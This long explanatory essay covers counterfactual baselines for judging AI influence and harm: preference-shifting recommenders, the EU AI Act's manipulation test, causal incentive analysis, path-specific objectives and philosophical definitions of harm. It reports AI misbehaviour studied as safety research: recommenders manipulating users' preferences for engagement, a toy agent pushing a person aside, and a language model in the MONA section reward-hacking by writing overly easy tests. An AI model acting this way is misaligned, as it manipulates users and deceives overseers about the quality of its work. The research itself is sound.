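They used two kinds of safe shift: no change from the user's initial preferences, and the natural preference shift, which is how the user's preferences would have changed without the recommender's influence. Ideally, the natural shift would be how preferences develop in someone who could see all the available content and choose freely among it. Nobody can do that, so they approximated it with a recommender that shows random items.

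If uₜ stands for the user's preferences at time t, and xₜ for the item they choose, then xₜ · uₜ is the item's value to them. The distance from a safe shift is

*D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]*

Both terms measure the value of the items the user chose with the new recommender. If an item is worth 0.9 to the user now but would have been worth 0.2 under their natural preferences, it adds 0.7 to D. The formula therefore measures whether the content would have suited the uninfluenced user, not how far the user's preferences moved. If the uninfluenced user would have valued every item just as much, D is zero, even if the user's preferences have changed in other ways.

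To penalise unsafe shifts, Carroll and colleagues trained a recommender to maximise the sum of the chosen items' values under the user's current, initial and natural preferences.

They tested this on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. Each user's preference was a direction on a circle, starting near 130°. Users tended to drift towards preferences that they expected the recommender to satisfy. They chose more predictably near 80° and 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting their preferences there. The table shows the total value of the chosen items under each set of preferences, averaged over 1,000 runs. "One-step" systems consider only the next choice, while "long-term" systems plan ahead.

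| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| One-step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system without a penalty ranks best of the four when judged by users' current preferences, and the long-term system with a penalty ranks worst. Their order reverses when they are judged by users' initial or natural preferences. Initial and natural preferences give the same ranking here, even though users' natural preferences drifted over time.

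The three values add up to 16.05 for the long-term system with the penalty and 6.33 for the one without. But the first system was trained to maximise this sum, so its higher score shows that the training worked but not that the sum measures what is good for users. The penalty also reduced engagement by 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight.

In practice, a company would have to use the network's estimates both to train a system and to score it. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the penalised system still scored higher than the unpenalised one, 15.15 to 7.17. With the simulated users' true preferences, the penalised system scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36, so the estimates made the unpenalised system look about twice as good as it was. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would gain by shifting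 preferences, which may not be true of every real platform.

### Why natural need not mean acceptable

The way people would have changed without a recommender can itself be harmful. In their 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues consider users who would have become more polarised without one. Penalising a system for departing from that path would discourage it from making those users less polarised. The researchers conclude that choosing this method involves a hidden value judgement.

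Another problem with the random recommender is that its feed depends on what content the platform has. If 80% of the articles on a news site favour the tax, about 80% of a random feed will too. A reader's "natural" shift would then partly reflect the decisions of whoever chose the site's articles.

Some systems are meant to change what people believe. A program that chooses mathematics exercises for students is useless if they end up believing what they would have believed without it. Some researchers avoid judging which changes are good by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but by that definition the mathematics program would be manipulative too.

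These objections matter less if a departure from natural shifts is only a warning sign of manipulation, rather than its definition. Carroll and colleagues said in 2022 that a large departure from safe shifts should prompt further investigation, and that their list of safe shifts would wrongly penalise some harmless systems. A company screening recommenders could accept those errors, but a regulator could not treat the same departure as proof of manipulation.

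### When the system can change the standard

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem into a general model. Ordinary reinforcement learning has one reward function. In their model, the reward function R_θ depends on the person's cognitive state θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change θ. A policy π influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the states they go through:

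*P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | doing nothing)*

Comparing a person with how they would have changed anyway applies the inaction baseline to their mind. The comparison shows whether they were influenced, but not whether the influence was good. To determine that, someone has to decide which version of the person should judge.

Their main example is Bob, whose recommender can show him conspiracy theories. Bob originally rates each one at −100 points, but seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each one at +100. If the recommender stops showing them, he returns to his original state. The next table gives the score for showing Bob a conspiracy theory on each of three days, assuming ordinary content is always worth 0.

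| Whose preferences judge | Bob starts as a sceptic | Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −300 | +300 |
| Bob's at each moment | +100 | +300 |
| Bob's at the end | +300 | +300 |
| Bob's without influence | −300 | −100 |

Judging the system by Bob's preferences at each moment rewards it for converting him from his scepticism, because the first day's loss is smaller than the later gains. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained on clicks over a long period implicitly use this standard. Judging by his final preferences is worse, because by then he approves even of the day he was converted. They compare this second standard with training language models on people's ratings of finished answers, which can reward flattery or hiding information.

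Judging a system by a user's initial preferences protects a sceptic from being turned into a conspiracy theorist, but it also rewards the system for keeping a theorist as he is. If Bob started as a theorist and lost interest in conspiracies by himself, the system would have a reason to convert him back. Asking him again from time to time what he wants may not help, because he would ask for more conspiracy content while he was still a theorist.

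Judging by uninfluenced preferences works best in this example. Without any influence, the theorist would be a sceptic from the second day, so the best plan is to show him one conspiracy theory and then stop. But this standard can also reward harmful influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek dreams of being a poet but never pursues it. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. Without the assistant he would keep his dream, so his initial and uninfluenced preferences both favour encouraging him. Under either standard, the assistant would therefore make him a poet and keep him one, even though he would lose 10 points per step by the preferences he would then have.

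Limiting how far ahead the system plans does not reliably prevent manipulation. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click will show clickbait, while one that plans further ahead may avoid clickbait because it erodes users' trust. But planning over a longer period also makes more kinds of influence possible and worthwhile for the system.

Carroll and colleagues suggest two stricter rules. One forbids any policy that changes how the person's preferences would have developed. The other allows influence only if every version of the person would rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing:

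*E[total R_θ under π] ≥ E[total R_θ under doing nothing], for every θ*

Both rules are very cautious. In Bob's case, only doing nothing satisfies the second rule, because the sceptic and the theorist disagree about every other policy. The rule also depends on what "doing nothing" means, which Carroll and colleagues admit can be hard to specify for a real product.

They doubt that mathematics alone can determine the right standard, because the same numbers can fit a case where the influence seems welcome. If the example were about piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories, and Bob disliked the first lesson but loved the rest, many people would want the system to go ahead.

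### Letting people decide how they change

Piano lessons may differ from conspiracy theories because Bob wants to become someone who enjoys the piano. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that such cases should be decided by meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, someone might enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike mushrooms and wish they liked them. On this view, comparing people with how they would have changed without the recommender is the wrong test, because some people welcome the shift it causes.

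People can also care about how they change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call this a preference-change preference. The voter might be happy to end up at 0.65 after reading good arguments, but not after a feed has exploited her fears. A baseline based only on where she ends up does not distinguish these cases.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change a user and ask for consent before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers. But the request has to describe the change relative to some baseline. The recommender could truthfully tell the voter that its feed will raise her support for the tax by 0.15, or that it will leave her support 0.05 lower than a chronological feed would. Her answer might depend on which description she is given.

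Meta-preferences can change too, though Ashton and Franklin think they are more stable than ordinary preferences. They warn that a recommender might first shift a user's meta-preferences and then change the user in ways the user now approves of. Designers would then have to choose between the user's earlier and later meta-preferences, the same problem they had with Bob. Carroll and colleagues (2024) give an example where this choice is hard even though the AI has done nothing wrong. Alice tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference, so Alice's first instruction doesn't necessarily take priority over her request for the burger.

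Meta-preferences are still useful evidence. Carroll and colleagues (2023) suggest that a platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and ask afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. If a user wants to spend much less time there and disapproves of how they have changed, that is a reason for concern even without an estimate of how they would have changed anyway.

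### The EU's test

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, contains a counterfactual test for manipulation. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the distortion appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, causes them to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It has been in force since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

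Article 5 doesn't define "otherwise". *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* describes the alternative in two ways. Its explanation of manipulative techniques refers to decisions people would not normally have made without them. Its explanation of deceptive techniques refers to behaviour that would not have happened without exposure to the AI system or its deceptive content.

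Removing a technique and removing a system can give opposite answers. Suppose a savings app recommends a risky fund and falsely claims that the offer ends tonight. A customer buys the fund and loses most of her savings. She would have left her money in the bank without the app, but she would still have bought the fund if the app had only left out the false deadline. The app caused her decision, but the false deadline didn't. Removing only the technique fits the law better, because Article 5 requires the technique to cause the decision. If the comparison removed the whole app, a company could be liable for the effects of honest advice because a harmless trick came with it.

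However, the customer's own decision may not settle the case. The guidelines draw on EU consumer law, where it is enough that a practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision. For a system that affects a group, authorities should consider the average member of the group it targets. If the false deadline would probably have changed that person's decision, the app could still break the law.

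An average can also hide manipulation. If personalised messages make half of a group much keener to buy and the other half much less keen, the average may not change. The guidelines therefore let authorities examine the effect on specific people when the manipulation is highly personalised or affects vulnerable groups. The guidelines are not binding, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) explains, and the EU's Court of Justice gives the final interpretation.

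The test concerns behaviour, so it might miss a system that changes what people want long before they act on it. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) raised this objection to a draft of the law in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* and proposed that the law cover preferences as well. The final text still refers to behaviour and decisions. The guidelines narrow the gap a little by including the way people form opinions and beliefs, and by counting harm that takes time to appear.

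### What a persuasion trial compares

Under the guidelines, authorities should consider scientific evidence about a system's likely effects. Researchers can get such evidence from a trial in which people are randomly assigned to talk to a chatbot or join a control group. The measured effect depends on what the control group does.

In a hypothetical trial, average support for a policy starts at 50 out of 100 in every group and rises to 60 among people who talk to a chatbot.

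| Control group | Final support | Chatbot's effect | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 52 | +8 | The effect of the whole conversation |
| Static text | 57 | +3 | What a conversation adds to a written message |
| Human persuader | 61 | −1 | The effect of replacing a person with a chatbot |
| Same chatbot, accurate arguments only | 59 | +1 | What the chatbot's other techniques add |

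A headline could correctly report that the chatbot moved people by eight points compared with no message, or that it was less persuasive than a human. A before-and-after comparison would give ten points, but the group that received no message also moved by two. The three-point difference between the chatbot and the static text measures the effect of conversation only if both use the same arguments. If the text contains fewer, the difference partly reflects the chatbot's extra arguments.

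None of the first three controls can show manipulation, because a chatbot could gain eight points over silence just by giving people good reasons. The last control comes closest to the question in Article 5, and in this example it suggests that accurate arguments account for seven of the eight points.

Even a well-designed trial can't establish what a particular person would otherwise have done. Suppose 30% of the people who talk to a sales chatbot buy a product, compared with 20% of a control group. As with Ted's exposure to asbestos, these figures only narrow the probability that the chatbot changed a particular buyer's decision to somewhere between one third and 1, because they don't show how many people the chatbot dissuaded from buying.

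## Incentive analysis: influence compared with which decision

A persuasion trial measures how much a system has influenced people, but designers can also work out in advance whether the system would gain anything by influencing them. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses such incentives with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of an agent's decisions, the chance events around them, and the utilities the agent tries to maximise. An arrow into a decision represents information the agent has when it decides, and every other arrow represents a causal influence.

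One of their examples is a recommender that chooses posts to get clicks. In a slightly simplified form, its diagram has four variables:

- The user's original opinions influence their later opinions, and the recommender has information about them.
- The posts shown are the decision. They influence the user's later opinions and the clicks.
- The user's later opinions also influence the clicks.
- The clicks are the utility.

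Suppose the recommender can show either moderate or partisan posts, and the number of clicks depends on the user's later opinions:

| Posts shown | Clicks if opinions are neutral | Clicks if opinions are partisan |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 5 | 2 |
| Partisan | 3 | 6 |

The user starts out neutral. Moderate posts leave the user neutral and get 5 clicks. Partisan posts make the user partisan and get 6, so a recommender that maximises clicks shows partisan posts.

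### Three incentives

An agent has an **instrumental control incentive** on a variable X if influencing X is a way for it to gain utility. Formally, for every optimal policy,

*E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]*

Here o is what the agent observes and U is its total utility. X_d is the value X would take if the decision were d, and U(X_d) is the utility if X took that value while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision. In the example, the recommender actually shows partisan posts and gets 6 clicks. If d is to show moderate posts, X_d is a neutral user, who would give partisan posts only 3 clicks. The two sides differ, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

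If d were a different set of partisan posts with the same effect on opinions, both sides would be 6. Everitt and colleagues' formula doesn't specify d. An earlier version, in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), counts the incentive as present if any alternative decision makes a difference. This removes the need to choose a particular d, although the size of the difference still depends on which d is used.

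To have an instrumental control incentive on X, the agent must also be able to influence X. *Incentives from a Causal Perspective* gives the example of Mr Jones, who wants green grass and so might value control over the weather. He has no instrumental control incentive on the weather because he can't change it. For the same reason, the recommender has no such incentive on the user's original opinions.

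An agent has a **response incentive** on X if, under every optimal policy, some change to X would change its decision:

*D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε)*

D is the actual decision, D_x is the decision if someone set X to x, and ε stands for the background conditions, which are the same in both cases. Designers want a response incentive on a shutdown command but may not want one on an applicant's race. Everitt and colleagues imagine a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school people attend, the school affects their grades, and gender affects neither. An accurate predictor ignores gender but uses the school, so changing an applicant's race could change the prediction. Removing the school from the predictor's inputs removes the response incentive on race.

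Neither incentive covers influence that happens as a side effect. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, therefore adds the **impact incentive**. An agent has one on X if every optimal policy π takes X far enough from where a baseline policy π′ would leave it:

*E[δ(X_π, X_π′)] > c*

δ measures distance and c is a threshold. Suppose neutral opinions count as 0, partisan opinions as 1, and c is 0.5. Compared with a feed of moderate posts, the recommender has an impact incentive on the user's opinions, because the distance is 1. Compared with a rival's partisan feed that has the same effect, the distance is 0 and it has no impact incentive.

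### What the graph can rule out

Each incentive has a test that uses only the arrows:

| Incentive on X | The graph must contain | What else someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Response | A path from X to the decision, ignoring information that can't help the agent | Nothing, because any change to X counts |
| Instrumental control | A path from the decision through X to a utility | An alternative decision, to measure the incentive's size |
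| Impact | A path from the decision to X, and one from the decision to a utility | A baseline policy, a distance measure and a threshold |

If the graph fails the test, the incentive is absent under every choice of baseline, because the two sides of the formula for instrumental control are equal for every decision d. For example, if posts couldn't influence opinions, the user's opinions would be the same under every d. If opinions couldn't influence clicks, changing them would not change the utility.

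The tests can give different results for the same variable. Suppose the posts also keep users awake, but sleep has no effect on clicks. The graph rules out an instrumental control incentive on sleep because no path runs from sleep to clicks. It doesn't rule out an impact incentive, because the posts influence both sleep and clicks.

If the diagram passes a test, the incentive is possible but not certain. For example, if partisan posts got 6 clicks from neutral users too, the diagram would have the same arrows, but the recommender would gain nothing by changing anyone's opinions. The arrows also don't show how strong an incentive is.

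When an agent makes several decisions, its incentive at one can depend on what it does at the others. Carey gives the example of a lock with the combination 9-9. The agent has a reason to control the second digit only if it has set the first to 9, because otherwise it can't open the lock.

Carey shows that if there is no path of the kind instrumental control requires, there is also no intention as Ward and colleagues define it. When the path exists, the direction of the comparison can matter. Ward and colleagues' test starts from the alternative policy and supposes that the outcome is guaranteed. If the user were certain to become partisan, moderate posts would get 2 clicks, fewer than 6. So, with moderate posts as the only alternative, the recommender doesn't intend to change the user's opinions.

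Carey proposes a second test that starts from the actual policy and removes its influence on the user's opinions. If those opinions stayed neutral, partisan posts would get 3 clicks, fewer than the 5 that moderate posts would have earned. By this test, the recommender does intend to change the user's opinions. The two tests give different results because getting 6 clicks requires both partisan posts and a partisan user. The two directions of activation patching can give different results for the same reason.

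### Deciding what to draw

The graph can show whether there is an incentive to influence a variable only if it includes that variable. If a designer draws a single arrow from posts to clicks and leaves out opinions, the graph still correctly summarizes how posts affect clicks, but nobody can use it to find an incentive to change opinions.

Drawing the right variables may not be enough, because someone also has to decide what counts as the agent and its utility. Carey illustrates this with a program that uses Q-learning. It observes a state, makes one decision, and receives a reward that depends on the next state. There are two natural ways to draw it:

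- The agent is the whole program and its utility is the reward. A path runs from the decision through the next state to the reward, so the program may have an instrumental control incentive on the next state.
- The agent is the part of the program that picks the action with the highest estimated reward, and its utility is that estimate. The program calculates the estimate from the current state and the action alone, so no path runs through the next state and there is no such incentive.

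The program behaves identically under both descriptions. The second description treats its influence on the next state as a side effect, but Carey warns that this influence could be just as finely tuned to the program's objective as under the first. The estimate already includes the reward the program can expect from changing the next state.

The same problem can affect attempts to remove an incentive. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions. The user's later opinions then have no path to the utility. They note that this works only if the predictions don't include the effects of opinion change, so they suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if users saw it by itself. One commenter on a later critique objected that showing each user a single post would leave much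 less training data.

### Path-specific objectives

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn this kind of remedy into a general method. They call part of the world delicate if a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs may be delicate because it could be unethical to rank them. Designers know how the hardware that calculates an agent's reward should work, but it may still be delicate because an agent that altered it might also remove the penalty for altering it.

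A path-specific objective rewards the agent only for effects that don't pass through the delicate state, Z. The designer chooses a default action ā and works out Z_ā, the value that Z would take after it. The score for an action a is

*U(a, Z_ā) − U(ā)*

The first term is the utility of doing a while Z keeps its default value. The second is the utility of the default action, which cancels out when the agent compares actions, as in reward design. But the default also determines Z_ā in the first term, so the choice of default can change which action is best.

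Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to choose the value of Z:

| Method | Value given to the delicate state | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | The value it would reach under a trusted default policy | Designers can simulate the whole system |
| State baseline | The value that a rule predicts from its previous value | Designers know how it normally changes |
| Fixed state | A recorded value, such as the one at the start | It changes little |

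They consider the policy baseline the most principled. For a recommender, it is much like Carroll and colleagues' natural preference shifts. Whichever method the designer uses, the value must not depend on the action the agent is choosing, because that dependence would restore the path the method is meant to remove.

Ordinary experiments can't measure most of these scores when effects build up over several steps. For example, researchers can't show someone partisan posts while giving them the opinions they would have had after seeing moderate ones. Farquhar and colleagues note that designers can calculate the scores in a simulation, or estimate them with further assumptions.

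### Same clicks, different recommendation

Suppose the recommender's present feed has already made the user partisan. A designer wants to remove the incentive to change opinions and considers two values at which to hold them. The click counts come from the table at the start of the section:

| Opinions held at | Moderate posts | Partisan posts | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, as they were originally | 5 | 3 | Moderate |
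| Partisan, where the present feed has put them | 2 | 6 | Partisan |

Neither version rewards the recommender for changing the user's opinions, because those opinions are the same for both posts in each row. The graph therefore shows no instrumental control incentive on opinions in either version, even though the two versions recommend opposite posts.

The second version still benefits from a change that an earlier system made. If the company updates the held value every month, each update will treat the previous month's shift as given, even if it was a by-product. The first version avoids this, but serves the user according to opinions they no longer hold. If the user is still partisan, moderate posts will get only 2 clicks. Someone who became partisan through conversations with friends might reasonably object to a feed designed for their former self. The diagram doesn't show which version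 is better, because it has the same arrows whether the feed or the friends changed the user's mind.

An impact penalty would instead make the distance between the user's opinions and a baseline part of the recommender's utility. As Carey points out, this creates an instrumental control incentive on opinions, because the agent gains by keeping them near the baseline. He recommends path-specific objectives when designers want to prevent deliberate manipulation but leave people free to change for other reasons. An impact penalty is more suitable when designers know what value they want and expect the agent to defend it, for example by suppressing extremist posts from political groups.

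### The barging agent and the recommender

Farquhar and colleagues first tested their method on an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 point. The short path is worth 10, but a person is standing in the way. The agent can push the person into a river and then take the short path.

The person's position is the delicate state. An ordinary agent pushes the person off the path and earns 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its rewards as if the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does. On that assumption, pushing is useless, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1 point.

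The team then made the agent take a random action 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident. After a push, it took the short path, because the person was no longer in the way. It earned 1.43 points on average. When the team subtracted 11 points for each push, it averaged 0.9, compared with −1 for the ordinary agent. This baseline starts again from the present state, like the stepwise inaction baseline for side effects, so the agent can benefit from damage it has already done. The agent also has no reason to pull the person out of the river.

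The second experiment used a simulated recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and those who clicked became more likely to return. A population of neural networks learned to recommend articles, and every 10 steps, copies of the best performers replaced the worst. This selection gave the networks an incentive to make users' tastes more predictable. To remove that incentive, the team scored the networks with users' preferences held at a baseline value. The team didn't treat loyalty as delicate, because they thought it was acceptable to win loyalty through good recommendations.

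The simulation tested all three methods. The fixed state was the user's starting preferences, the policy baseline was a feed of random articles, and the state baseline assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic grew slightly at every step. All three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts without much loss of accuracy, and the policy baseline did marginally better than the others. In this simulation, removing the incentive mattered more than the choice of baseline. That may not hold elsewhere, because the effect of the baseline depends on whether the held values favour different posts, as the click example shows.

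### Influence without an incentive

None of the three methods stopped users' preferences from drifting. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because users grew more interested in anything they saw. Accurate recommendations caused more, since they showed users the same topics more often.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that their method is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens when someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. Political beliefs might be fairly stable because people already encounter influences from many directions. But a recommender that gains nothing from radicalising a user could still do so if the posts that interest the user most also happen to be radicalising. Stability is hard to prove because designers would have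 to show that no normal behaviour causes harm.

*Counterfactual Control Incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) describes a more serious failure, in which an agent behaves as though the incentive were still there. In the paper's example, a mobile game chooses opponents for new players. A player who loses to an expert with an expensive weapon may conclude that the weapon is the key to winning and buy it. To remove the incentive to mislead players, the designer rewards the game for the purchases that players would make if they still ranked the weapons as they did at first.

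This remedy works if the opponent carries either a longsword or a flashier sword that costs more but is no better. In both cases players learn that swords are useful, and with their original ranking they would buy the cheaper one. If the expensive weapon is instead a mace, losing to it changes the player's ranking but also teaches the player how to use a mace. The game then has to predict what a player who has learned about maces but kept the original ranking would buy, and no such player appears in its data. Past purchases of maces can be explained equally well by the changed ranking or by the new knowledge. The remedy works if the game attributes them to the ranking, but if it attributes them to the knowledge, it will keep matching players with mace-wielding experts.

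The problem resembles spoofing in ablation, where a substitute value creates a combination of signals that never occurred in training. One of the researchers behind the original method agreed that an agent could still influence a variable as a side effect. Armstrong replied that the danger was greater, because the agent could learn to act as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. Another commenter suggested also holding the player's knowledge at its original value. But each extra variable held this way makes the game worse at selling weapons, and the commenter thought picking opponents at random would be simpler.

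### Recent uses

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses these diagrams to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes diagram analysis as a way to find the incentives a system already has, and instead proposes adding incentives to a running system and measuring whether its behaviour changes.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the test for instrumental control to the training of language models. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the first step partly for what happens in the second, and the model learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. The paper's method rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later,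 so the diagram has no path from the first step through later states to that step's reward. The model trained this way scored lower on the training reward but much better on high-quality tests it had not seen.

The model still has an incentive to make its actions look good to the overseer, because its reward depends on the overseer's approval. That approval must also not depend on what actually happens next. When the team let it depend on outcomes, the model could again gain from influencing later steps, and reward hacking could return.

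## Definitions of harm and the default action

An AI system can harm people without having any incentive to influence them, so designers also need a definition of harm. The most widely accepted one is the counterfactual comparative account, under which an event harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off had the event not occurred (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, 2023, *Doing Harm*).

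### Omission and pre-emption

The omission problem is that the counterfactual account of harm seems to count some harmless decisions as harmful. In a standard example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman's decision harms Robin. Critics reply that Batman only failed to benefit him.

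Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, accepts the implication. He argues that the Joker harms Robin a little by depriving him of the golf clubs. Since the Joker does this only by changing Batman's mind, Batman's change of mind must harm Robin too. If the loss of golf clubs seems too trivial to count as harm, the definition can require a minimum loss. Hanna also denies that the account turns every missed benefit into a harm. If Batman briefly considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it, the decision may not harm Robin, because Batman might otherwise have forgotten the idea and left Robin no better off.

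The philosopher Justin Klocksiem suggests instead that Robin suffers a harm but Batman doesn't do harm, because Batman isn't responsible for it. Carlson and colleagues object that anyone who does something that is a harm to Robin harms him, just as anyone who performs a kick is kicking.

The account can also miss real harm. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did him no harm. This pre-emption problem resembles the case of the two drones that could each have put out a fire alone.

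Some philosophers respond by changing the baseline or the test. *What it means for an event to harm* defends the view that an event harms people by causing them to be worse off than they were before, which is a historical baseline. On this view, the heart attack harms Batman, while Robin is no worse off than before. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, keeps the counterfactual comparison but gives priority to the alternatives relevant in the situation.

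### Harm compared with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, require the user of their definition to name the alternative. The harm done by an action a, in circumstances x and with outcome y, is

*h(a, x, y) = E[max(0, U(ā, x, Y_ā) − U(a, x, y)) | a, x, y]*

Here ā is the default action, Y_ā is the outcome it would have produced, and U is the affected person's utility. The formula averages over what might have happened under the default, given what did happen. The "max" counts only cases where the default would have been better, so possible gains can't cancel possible losses.

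The choice of default action determines whether an omission counts as harm. If Alice has no obligation to give Bob golf clubs, the default is to keep them, and keeping them does no harm. If Alice works in a shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, and keeping them harms him.

To handle pre-emption, Richens and colleagues hold some of the action's effects fixed, much as path-specific objectives do. Suppose Alice steals Bob's clubs moments before Eve would have. Richens and colleagues hold fixed that Eve stole nothing and ask what would have happened if Alice had stolen nothing either. Bob would still have his clubs, so Alice harmed him.

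Someone has to decide when to hold effects fixed. Richens and colleagues discuss two cases with the same causal structure. In one, a thief takes $1 from Bob, which stops a better thief from taking $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death. They hold the better thief's behaviour fixed, so the first theft counts as harmful. They don't hold the torturer's behaviour fixed, because Alice shot Bob in order to prevent the torture.

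### Two treatments that save equally many

Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive in total. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. They report that doctors favour treatment 1 even though the survival rates are equal.

In the model, 50% of patients would recover untreated, 40% resist treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2, and these traits are independent. The table shows the share of patients each choice harms, meaning those who die but would have survived under the default.

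| Default action | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Treatment 1 | 30% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 40% | 16% | 0% |

If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies under it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have recovered untreated, so it harms 10% of all patients.

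When each treatment is compared with the other, the ranking becomes a tie. Treatment 1 fails to save 20% of patients, and treatment 2 would have saved 80% of those, so treatment 1 harms 16%. The same calculation gives 16% for treatment 2. The 16% figure depends on the outcomes of the two treatments being independent, but the tie does not. If two treatments have equal survival rates, the number of patients whom only the first saves must equal the number whom only the second saves.

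The tie comes from using a different default for each treatment. With a single default, the default action always scores zero harm, because an action can't do worse than itself. Making treatment 2 the default for both therefore reverses the original ranking.

As with Ted's exposure to asbestos, trial data alone would not determine these numbers. If 50% of patients survive without treatment and 80% survive with either treatment, each treatment could be harming anywhere from 0% to 20% of patients compared with no treatment.

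### A default utility instead

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. On their definition, an act harms a person if:

1. the outcome's utility is below the default, and
2. the act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

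The causal test compares what happened with what would have happened under the alternative, but it can hold other facts as they actually were. Batman was already dead from the heart attack, so the cannonball did not kill him. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack harmed him. In the golf clubs case, the default is Robin's utility without the clubs. Robin is not below that default, so Batman did not harm him.

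In *Quantifying Harm*, published the same year, Beckers and colleagues measure the amount of harm as

*max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))*

where d is the default utility, o the actual outcome and o′ the better one. If several alternatives qualify, they use the one that gives the largest harm. For example, suppose a 20% tip is customary and Alice's bill is $100, but she has only $5 in cash. If she tips $1, she harms the waiter by $4, not $19, because $5 was the most she could have given.

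They also analyse the two treatments, taking a cure as the default utility and considering every alternative. Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients, the ones who die but would have survived under treatment 2. Treatment 2 harms all 20% who die under it. Of these, 16% would have survived under treatment 1. The other 4% would have died whatever the doctor did, but they count as harmed because treatment 2 killed them before the disease could. Without these pre-empted deaths, the two treatments would harm the same share of patients. By the same definition, leaving patients untreated harms 46% of them, because half die and at least one treatment would have saved 92% of those.

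The two accounts can also give different answers about a self-driving car. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a car will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds, but its driver, Bob, is allowed 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a fence, which injures Bob less than the collision would have. Under Richens and colleagues' definition, the car did not harm Bob if the default action is to drive straight on. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, it did harm him if the default utility is the utility of being uninjured.

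Beckers and colleagues add a category of strict harm, which excludes cases where the alternative would have left the person worse off. The manufacturer can therefore say that the car did not strictly harm Bob. But Bob claims that he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If the model includes alerting Bob as an option, the harm is strict, and if alerting him is the default action, the car harmed him on the other account too.

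### What each side objects to

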